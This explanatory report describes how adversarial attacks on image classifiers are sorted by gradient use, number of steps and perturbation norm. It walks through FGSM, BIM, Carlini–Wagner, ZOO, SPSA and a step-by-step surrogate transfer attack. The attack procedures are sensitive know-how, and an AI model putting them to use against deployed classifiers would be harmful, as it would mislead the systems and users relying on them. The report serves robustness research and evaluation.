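# Classifying adversarial attacks by gradient use, number of steps and perturbation norm

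## What an adversarial attack is and how attacks are sorted

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The network GoogLeNet recognised a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a "gibbon" after each pixel value was changed by at most 0.007, too little for a person to notice. Random noise causes misclassification far less often, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016).

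The attacker in this setting changes only the input to a trained model, not its weights. Corrupting the training data (poisoning) and stealing a model's parameters are separate subjects.

Researchers have published many adversarial attacks since 2014. They commonly sort them by whether the attack uses the model's gradients, whether it takes one step or many, and which norm measures the change to the input.

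### The classifier and its gradient

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the size that the network Inception-v3 takes in, has $n = 268{,}203$. The classifier turns these numbers into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

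$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network that classifies images as cat, dog or car outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. The softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an input whose true class is $y$. It is usually the cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, which is about 0.41 for the cat and falls towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. Many attacks instead use the margin loss, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 2 − 1 = 1. The margin loss is negative when the model misclassifies the input, so an attacker tries to lower the margin loss or raise the cross-entropy.

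The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation computes the whole list with one forward pass through the network and one backward pass that applies the chain rule from the loss to the pixels, however many pixels there are. Training also relies on backpropagation, but it uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and the aim is to lower the loss.

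### Perturbations and their size

An attack changes an input $x$ into an altered input $x'$. The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$, and $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model classifies $x$ correctly and $x'$ incorrectly. The altered input must also be a valid image, so the attack has to keep every pixel value within the allowed range, often by clipping values that fall outside it. This range is 0 to 1 in some papers and 0 to 255 in others, which is a common source of confusion. A change of 8 on the 0–255 scale is about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale.

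An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a specific wrong class chosen beforehand by the attacker. The difference is large on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack there may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, so Kurakin and colleagues also aimed for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for each image. Attacks should be compared on the same goal, because little can be inferred about success at one goal from the success rate at the other.

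How small a perturbation is depends on how one measures it. The family of measures in general use is the ℓp norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Take an image of four grey pixels, $x = (0.50, 0.30, 1.00, 0.10)$, and an altered version, $x' = (0.52, 0.26, 1.00, 0.14)$. The perturbation is $\delta = (0.02, -0.04, 0, 0.04)$, and its size is:

- in ℓ0, the number of changed coordinates: 3
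- in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes: 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10
- in ℓ2, the Euclidean length: √(0.0004 + 0.0016 + 0.0016) = 0.06
- in ℓ∞, the largest single change: 0.04

(ℓ0 is a norm only by custom. Doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but the count of changed coordinates would still be 3. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels instead, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values has moved.)

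A perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, and it must be stated together with the norm that measures size. With ε = 0.05, the perturbation above is within the budget under ℓ∞ but exceeds it under ℓ2. The choice of norm also affects which perturbations suit the attacker. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can change all four pixels by 0.04, because the ℓ∞ norm is the same as for changing one pixel, although the ℓ2 norm doubles to 0.08.

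For small changes the loss is nearly linear, so it rises by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for pixel $i$. If the gradient in the four-pixel example were (1.5, −2, 0.1, 0.5), the perturbation would add 0.03 + 0.08 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.13 to the loss. This increase is small, but real images have far more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ size stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions cancel on average.

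This linearity may not be the main reason adversarial examples exist. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, listed several rival explanations and found no consensus. The linearity argument does explain why the gradient is so useful to an attacker.

Attackers pose the search itself in two ways. A fixed-budget attack looks for the greatest error within a given ε:

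$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

A minimum-norm attack searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that causes an error with the smallest $\|\delta\|_p$. It returns a distance for each image, whereas a fixed-budget attack returns a success or a failure.

### The three labels and five attacks

Five attacks recur throughout the literature and cover most of the scheme. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that move in small steps. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), short for zeroth order optimization, keeps much of that attack but estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Uesato,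 O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, also estimated gradients from outputs, using an older technique, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA).

A gradient-based attack computes gradients by backpropagation through the target model or a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker controls. A gradient-free attack uses no backpropagation through any model. Some attacks in this second group, such as ZOO and SPSA, still estimate a gradient by other means, so the name "gradient-free" is awkward for them, and authors do not all use it in the same way. One-step attacks update the input once, and iterative attacks update it repeatedly. Attacks are also labelled by the norm used to measure the perturbation.

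| Attack | Authors | Year | Gradient use | Steps | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Goodfellow and colleagues | 2014 | gradient-based | one | ℓ∞ |
| BIM | Kurakin and colleagues | 2016 | gradient-based | many | ℓ∞ |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | gradient-based | many | ℓ2 |
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | 2017 | gradient-free | many | ℓ2 |
| SPSA | Uesato and colleagues | 2018 | gradient-free | many | ℓ∞ |

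The years in this report are when each paper first became public. Reference lists often give the conference year instead, which is 2015 for FGSM and 2017 for BIM and Carlini–Wagner.

FGSM, BIM and SPSA keep the norm of the perturbation within a limit, while Carlini–Wagner and ZOO are designed to make it small. The norm column doesn't show this difference, and it lists only the norm each attack usually uses. Carlini and Wagner published ℓ0 and ℓ∞ attacks in the same paper as their ℓ2 attack, and a close relative of FGSM works in ℓ2 by dividing the gradient by its ℓ2 length.

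No gradient-free attack in the table takes a single step. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) remark in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that the distinction between one-step and iterative methods matters mostly for white-box attacks, which have full access to the model's internals.

### Where the scheme comes from

The labels were in use before the scheme that combines them. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues contrasted a "fast" method with an "iterative" one, and Carlini and Wagner built a separate attack for each of three norms. The gradient label comes mostly from the ZOO paper, in which Chen and colleagues charted attacks by whether the attacker can reach the network's internals ("back propagation") and whether the attacker can submit any input and observe the output ("query"). White-box attackers can backpropagate, while black-box attackers can only query.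 In the paper's "no-box" setting, attackers can do neither, so they have to build their examples on their own model and hope that these also work on the target.

That chart sorts attackers by what they can access, which is slightly different from sorting algorithms by whether they use gradients. Uesato and colleagues put the second distinction into explicit terms a few months later, when they contrasted "gradient-based" with "gradient-free" optimisation.

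Meanwhile, surveys had begun to list these properties together. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) listed the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack was "one-time" or iterative, how the perturbation was measured, and several other properties, such as the attacker's goal. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) listed similar properties for twelve attacks in one table.

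These early tables should be read with care. Yuan and colleagues listed FGSM and BIM under "element-wise" perturbations, whereas almost everyone now puts them under ℓ∞. Akhtar and Mian's table gives ℓ∞ for L-BFGS, the attack with which Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated adversarial examples on deep networks, although the formula in Akhtar and Mian's own text minimises the ℓ2 norm. It is safer to classify an attack using the formula in the paper that introduced it.

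This exact scheme appears in a study of small devices, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, in which Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) tested networks that store their weights, or their weights and internal signals, in very few bits. Their table has a column for each of the five attacks, with ticks showing which are gradient-based, gradient-free, one-step, iterative, ℓ∞ and ℓ2. They wanted both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks because rounding a number to a few bits has no useful derivative. Backpropagation through such a network therefore relies on an approximation, and an attack that follows the approximation can fail even though adversarial examples exist. They concluded that quantization offers no robust protection and causes severe gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are absent, tiny, noisy or misleading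 although adversarial examples exist.

Researchers have used competing criteria to sort attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts them by the information they use: gradients, confidence scores, training data for a substitute model, or only the final decision. Under this scheme, ZOO is "score-based", while FGSM, BIM and Carlini–Wagner are all gradient-based. The software library *Foolbox* (2017) also has a "decision-based" group, for attacks that need neither gradients nor probabilities. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, called the norm the most important and common criterion.

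Papers still group attacks differently. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) classes FGSM, BIM and Carlini–Wagner together as gradient-based. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024) puts Carlini–Wagner in an "optimization-based" group, separate from its gradient-based and gradient-free groups. *VoteAlign* (2026) first divides attacks into white-box and black-box, then divides the black-box attacks into those that use surrogates and those that use queries. Separating Carlini–Wagner from the gradient-based attacks is the choice most likely to mislead, because Carlini–Wagner depends on backpropagation as much as FGSM does.

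### What people use the labels for

Anyone who tests a classifier has to choose a few attacks from a long list, and the labels help them avoid choosing several similar ones. *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic* (2019) used attacks from different categories in a standard software library. It included a one-step relative of FGSM, two iterative attacks (BIM and Carlini–Wagner), and the gradient-free attack SPSA. SPSA needed more than three hours for each batch of 100 images, and fifteen batches at that speed take almost two days. Time can also decide which attack an attacker uses. Yuan and colleagues advise a one-time attack for anyone who must produce adversarial examples in real time.

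Attack labels matter more when someone claims that a model is robust. A gradient-based attack can fail because the model has few adversarial examples within the budget, or because its gradients don't help the attack find them, and the accuracy figure looks the same either way. An attack with a different label can help to tell these cases apart. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports such a check on a model trained partly on unlabelled images. The model classified 61.1% of inputs correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative gradient-based attack closely related to BIM, and 64.9% under SPSA, which is gradient-free. SPSA was slightly less effective overall, as one would expect if the gradients were informative, and it rarely beat PGD on individual images. An SPSA figure far below 61.1% would have undermined the claim of robustness.

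Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, found that networks trained on FGSM examples often learned to mask their gradients. These networks looked strongly robust against gradient-based attacks but had no robustness against gradient-free ones. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran both PGD and SPSA on every model and took the lower accuracy as its robustness.

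## What the attacker can see and whether the attack uses gradients

Schwinn and colleagues had the weights of every network they tested, but SPSA needs only a network's outputs. Their SPSA runs were white-box if the label describes what the attacker has, and black-box if it describes what the algorithm uses. Papers use these terms in both senses, often without saying which. It is simpler to ask separately what the attacker can get from the target model and what the algorithm does with gradients.

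### Levels of access

A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, and can therefore read off the logits for any input as well as backpropagate.

Many black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see confidence scores. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023; SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge") distinguishes services that return a score for every class from those that return only the top few. Google's Cloud Vision draws on tens of thousands of labels, so a full list of scores would be of little use to ordinary customers.

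Other services, such as a face-recognition tool that outputs "match" or "no match", return only a label. Attacks for this setting are called label-only, though many papers follow Brendel and colleagues in calling them decision-based.

The most restricted attacker cannot query the target before submitting the final input. Someone writing malware to get past a classifier on a victim's machine may be in this position. Chen and colleagues call this the "no-box" setting, and Akhtar and colleagues note that some people call such attacks "zero-knowledge".

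An attacker who has the weights can compute the scores, and one who has the scores can read off the label. Attackers can therefore always run an attack designed for someone with less access, so their access limits which algorithms they can use but doesn't determine which one they use.

Papers use "grey-box" in different ways. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, it means partial knowledge of the model, such as the architecture without the weights. But Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, use it for an attacker who has the weights and doesn't know that a defence is in place. They also call this attacker "zero-knowledge", which is close to the opposite of that term's no-query meaning. In *Keep It Real* (2025), even a "black-box" attacker may use the classifier's gradients, and is only unaware of the defence in front of it. A better word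 for an attacker who doesn't know about the defences is "naïve", which *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) uses.

### Four ways of using gradients

An attack can use backpropagation to compute the exact gradient of the target model, as FGSM, BIM and Carlini–Wagner do, or of a surrogate model. It can also estimate the target's gradient by comparing outputs for nearby inputs. ZOO and SPSA do this with scores, and HopSkipJump does it with labels alone. Other attacks do not use gradients. The Square Attack makes random changes and uses the scores to decide which to keep. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original by a random walk.

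Crossing these four options with the four levels of access gives sixteen combinations, of which twelve are possible:

| What the attacker gets from the target | Exact gradient of the target | Exact gradient of a surrogate | Gradient estimated from outputs | No gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | BIM | BIM on a surrogate, as an extra check | SPSA, run by the model's owner | Boundary Attack, run by the model's owner |
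| Scores | impossible | ODS-RGF | ZOO | Square Attack |
| Labels | impossible | FGSM on a surrogate trained on the target's labels | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
| No queries | impossible | BIM on a public model | impossible | frequency manipulation |

An attacker needs the target's weights to backpropagate through it, and at least some of its outputs to estimate its gradient. ODS-RGF is a mixed case, because it takes search directions from surrogates' gradients and then uses the target's scores to estimate a gradient along them. The bottom right cell is nearly empty. Suya and colleagues knew of only one attack that succeeds with no queries and no surrogate, and it works by manipulating an image's frequency content.

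In the top row, the attacker has the model's weights but ignores them. Testers run these attacks because a model's own gradients can be misleading.

### Competing definitions

Several papers merge the question of what the attacker can see with whether the attack uses gradients. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) first separate white-box from black-box attacks by how much the attacker knows. In the next sentence, they group "white-box or gradient-based attacks" together and say that black-box attacks rely only on the model's output. They then run the Boundary Attack as a black-box attack on models they held themselves.

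Saralajew and colleagues tested a well-known adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, counting only perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 1.5. Its accuracy was 94% under BIM and 52% under the Boundary Attack. This network's gradients were probably little help to BIM, and the researchers suspected that adversarial training had obscured them. The result doesn't show that attackers do better when they know less, because an attacker with the weights can run the Boundary Attack too.

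Researchers still commonly treat what the attacker can see and whether the attack uses gradients as one distinction. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call use of the gradient a key criterion for telling white-box from black-box attacks, although most of the black-box attacks they review use gradients. They also apply the term "gradient-based" to only one of six families of transfer attack, those that change how the gradient is calculated.

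Papers that keep the questions apart still disagree about "gradient-free". For Akhtar and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, a gradient-free attack involves no gradient computation of any model. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of attacks on models that classify rows of a table, say instead that gradient-free methods rely solely on the model's output. Suya and colleagues are stricter than either, since they exclude attacks that estimate a gradient. A transfer attack and an SPSA run by someone who has the weights show how much depends on the choice:

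| Source and definition | Transfer attack built by backpropagation | SPSA run with the weights at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Saralajew and colleagues: white-box means gradient-based | unclear, as it uses gradients but not the target's | white-box by access, black-box by method |
| Akhtar and colleagues: gradient-free means no gradient computation of any model | gradient-based | gradient-free, unless an estimate counts as computing a gradient |
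| Dyrmishi and colleagues: gradient-free means relying solely on output | gradient-based | gradient-free |
| Suya and colleagues: gradient-free also rules out estimated gradients | in neither group, as they divide only query-based attacks this way | gradient-estimation |

The backpropagation test from the previous section is still the clearest, because anyone can check it in the code. Under this test, a transfer attack of this kind is gradient-based and SPSA is gradient-free, whoever runs them. The definition based on output gives the same classifications here, but read literally it does not cover frequency manipulation, which uses neither gradients nor outputs.

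Sources also disagree about where transfer attacks belong within the black-box group. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) puts them under decision-based attacks, while *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) puts them under score-based attacks. *Back in Black* (2021) gives them their own category, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) does too, with separate sections for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability in its taxonomy. A separate category is better because a transfer attack may use scores, labels or no queries.

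### How a transfer attack works

A transfer attack needs a surrogate, which the attacker can train or borrow. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained one to attack a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only labels. They had uploaded the training images themselves, but the company's system chose the architecture and trained the model out of their sight. The attack went as follows:

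1. Collect a few inputs. They tried 150 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and separately 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target, record its labels, and train the surrogate on them.
4. Make a new input from each old one, $x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$, where $F_y$ is the surrogate's output for the label $y$ that the target gave, and $\lambda$ was 0.1. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3. They trained for six such rounds.
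5. Attack the finished surrogate with an ordinary white-box method. They used FGSM.
6. Submit the altered images to the target.

Step 4 puts the queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, so that the surrogate learns where the target switches from one class to another. Surrogates trained by querying the target with random noise failed to learn. The set doubles each time, so 100 drawn digits become 6,400 images, compared with the 50,000 that MetaMind's system used to train its model.

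The target misclassified 84.24% of the altered images when the surrogate started from MNIST images, and 78.72% when it started from the drawn digits. The perturbation was large, with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, and the target misclassified about 5% of unaltered images. The surrogates were mediocre classifiers, with accuracies of 81% and 67%. A surrogate has to copy the target's boundaries between classes, which it can do well enough to be useful without being very accurate.

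Digits are an easy case, and Suya and colleagues report that training a surrogate this way fails on complex image-classification tasks. Attackers can instead download a public pretrained network, which replaces the first four steps and needs no queries.

Attackers should keep running the attack after it fools the surrogate. In Suya and colleagues' targeted experiments, attacks reached full success on the surrogates almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. One method's success rate on the target rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer.

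### Why the surrogate has to resemble the target

In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the target's gradient was (1.5, −2, 0.1, 0.5). Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by 0.04, but can't increase the third because it is already at its maximum of 1. An attacker who knows the target's gradient moves the other three pixels in the right directions and raises the loss by about 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.16. If the attacker instead uses a surrogate whose gradient has the wrong sign for the fourth pixel only, the increase falls to 0.12. If the surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign for the second pixel only, the increase is 0.06 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.

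In ℓ2 the relation is simpler still. An attacker who takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient $g_s$ raises the target's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $g_t$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would gain $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_2$, so the cosine is the share that survives the transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies this cosine, or "gradient alignment", as one of the main factors in transfer. Another is how much the surrogate's loss would change if its owner trained it on a different sample of data. When it would change a lot, the attack may climb a peak that exists only in that one surrogate.

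The loss of transfer between different architectures can be severe. Wang and colleagues built untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried them on other ImageNet classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. These are some of their success rates:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 (also convolutional) | ViT (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
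| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to its success on the target. BIM almost always fooled the surrogate, but it transferred less well than FGSM, a much simpler attack. MI-FGSM adds momentum to BIM, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps, and this recovers some of the lost transferability.

The surrogate's architecture appears to affect how well attacks transfer, although Papernot and colleagues had concluded that it matters little. In their results, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures, and the best surrogate had the same architecture as the target. The surrogate and target can still be different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that deep networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every kind of classifier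 it studied except decision trees.

Two studies tested whether attacks transfer better from robust surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples built on adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more than examples built on standard ones, averaged over 32 surrogate–target pairs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared surrogates that all had some defence, and found no consistent link between how robust they were and how well attacks transferred. These results are compatible, because adversarial training may improve a surrogate even if further robustness does not. The second study also compared only ten models, which is too few to rule out a moderate link.

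A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may have been a bad match for the target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two surrogates, including at least one very similar to the target and at least one very different from it.

### A finer scheme for black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker has. Their scheme asks:

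- whether the attacker can query the target and adjust to its answers
- whether the answers are labels, the top few scores or all the scores
- how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely
- whether there is enough of that data to train a useful model

They also record whether the attacker can use pretrained models. This matters because an attacker who downloads a network trained on the target's data benefits from that data without having it.

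Half of the scheme's 24 combinations contained no attacks. Researchers had mostly studied attackers with no data of their own, or attackers whose data or pretrained surrogate matched the target's training data completely. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's training data, although anyone can collect such data from the internet. Only one attack was designed for services that return just the top few scores, which Suya and colleagues consider the most likely case for a deployed classifier.

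They tried to fill that last gap by adapting the Square Attack to use only the top score. Their version clearly beat the existing attack but usually did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. Extra information can't hurt an attacker who is free to ignore it, so the weakness must be in the algorithms.

Suya and colleagues also found that some published comparisons were unfair. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF compared it, using four surrogate models, with the Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could, by trying a transfer attack first and running the Square Attack only on the images where that failed.

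| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The apparent advantage of ODS-RGF came from its access to surrogates. Anyone comparing two black-box attacks should first check that both had access to the same resources.

### How to label an attack

1. Write down what the attacker gets from the target before the final submission: weights, all scores, a few scores, labels or nothing. Note separately whether the attacker knows about any defence. If the paper uses "grey-box" or "zero-knowledge", look up its definition.
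2. Find the update rule in the paper that introduced the attack. If it backpropagates through any model, the attack is gradient-based. Add whether that model is the target or a surrogate.
3. If there is no backpropagation, the attack is gradient-free. Add whether it estimates a gradient, and whether it does so from scores or labels.
4. If the attack combines methods, list them all. ODS-RGF is gradient-based through its surrogates, and it also estimates a gradient from scores.

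Schwinn and colleagues' SPSA runs are classified as "weights available, gradient-free, gradient estimated from scores". An attack that runs BIM on a downloaded ResNet-50 and sends the result once to an unknown classifier is classified as "no queries, gradient-based, surrogate".

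## Choosing the norm and the perturbation budget

A norm and a budget ε limit how far the attacker may move the image, and the norm also affects which direction is best. A label such as "no queries, gradient-based, surrogate" does not specify either one.

### What each norm lets an attacker do

An attacker with an ℓ0 budget may change a few pixels by any amount. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) mentions one such attack, which changed a network's prediction by altering a single pixel. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. Carlini and Wagner made Inception-v3 misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small to see.

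The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms lie between ℓ0 and ℓ∞, since both allow either a few large changes or many small ones. An attacker who halves the size of each change can, within the same budget, alter twice as many coordinates under ℓ1 and four times as many under ℓ2.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 coordinates. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) give the usual budgets for these images as 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

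| Budget | Largest change to one coordinate alone | Largest equal change to all 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ε = 12 | 1 (the full range) | 0.0039, or 1/255 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0090, or 2.3/255 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031, or 8/255 |

The ℓ1 budget is enough to turn four whole pixels from black to white.

### The best step under each norm

If we treat the loss as linear near the image, the attacker wants the $\delta$ within the budget that maximizes $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient.

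- **ℓ∞:** Each coordinate has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best step is $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which gains $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This is the step that FGSM takes.
- **ℓ2:** The gain depends on the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the step, so the best step points along the gradient. It is $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.
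- **ℓ1:** Each unit of budget spent on coordinate $i$ gains $|g_i|$. The attacker therefore spends everything on the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$, and gains $\varepsilon\max_i|g_i|$. If several coordinates tie for the largest, any split between them is equally good.

For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5), this gives:

| Norm | Best step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε(1, −1, 1) | (3 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 4.5ε |
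| ℓ2 | ε(0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | √(9 + 1 + 0.25) ε ≈ 3.20ε |
| ℓ1 | ε(1, 0, 0) | 3ε |

ε measures size in a different norm in each row, so the table does not show that the ℓ∞ attacker is the strongest of the three. The ℓ∞ step in the table has an ℓ2 size of 1.73ε and an ℓ1 size of 3ε.

All three gains are cases of one rule. The largest gain under an ℓp budget is $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is called the dual norm. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the matching step for any such norm:

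$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

Real networks are not linear. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps fall short of the true optimum by an amount of order ε², so halving a small budget ε cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

Attackers usually take the step in the same norm as the budget, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, but they don't have to. In the example above, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget who steps along the signs, scaled to length ε, gains 4.5ε/√3 ≈ 2.60ε, which is 19% less than the best step. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget who follows the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is ε, gains 3.42ε instead of 4.5ε.

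The allowed range of pixel values matters most under ℓ1. No coordinate can change by more than 1, so an attacker can't use a budget of 12 on a single one. Croce and Hein showed that the best step moves the coordinate with the largest gradient entry to the end of its range, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. For example, with the same gradient, an image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) and an ℓ1 budget of 0.8, the first coordinate can rise by only 0.4, so the other 0.4 goes into lowering the second. The gain is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 2.4 if the whole budget could go to the first coordinate.

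Croce and Hein calculated that, for random images, the best ℓ1 step changes more than 2ε coordinates on average, which is more than 24 for a budget of 12. Earlier ℓ1 attacks first reduced the perturbation to fit the budget and then clipped the pixel values, which could leave part of the budget unused. Croce and Hein found that, as a result, earlier papers had overestimated their models' robustness under ℓ1. Clipping does not cause this problem for a single ℓ∞ step, because each coordinate has its own limit and budget left unused at one coordinate cannot be used at another.

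Under ℓ0, a linear loss has no best step unless the pixel range limits the changes. With that limit, the attacker multiplies each coordinate's $|g_i|$ by the distance it can still move in the useful direction and changes the coordinates with the highest products. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues) uses a simpler ℓ0 step that moves only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. The simple ℓ1 step has the same form, so you can't tell from the step alone which of the two norms an attack uses.

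### Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable

Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 uses all of the usual ℓ∞ budget. The same change has an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual budget of 0.5, and an ℓ1 size of (8/255) × 3,072 ≈ 96, eight times the usual budget of 12. Conversely, changing one coordinate by 0.5 uses all of the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

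One could try to choose the budgets so that one covers another. If the ℓ2 budget were below 8/255, every perturbation it allowed would also be within the ℓ∞ budget, and if it were above 1.74, the reverse would hold. Between these values, each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, give the condition for any two norms with $p < q$ and $n$ coordinates:

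$$\varepsilon_q < \varepsilon_p < n^{1/p-1/q}\,\varepsilon_q$$

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets satisfy this condition for every pair of norms. In tests on normally trained models, every adversarial example from the ℓ1 attack exceeded the ℓ∞ budget, and every one from the ℓ∞ attack exceeded the ℓ1 budget.

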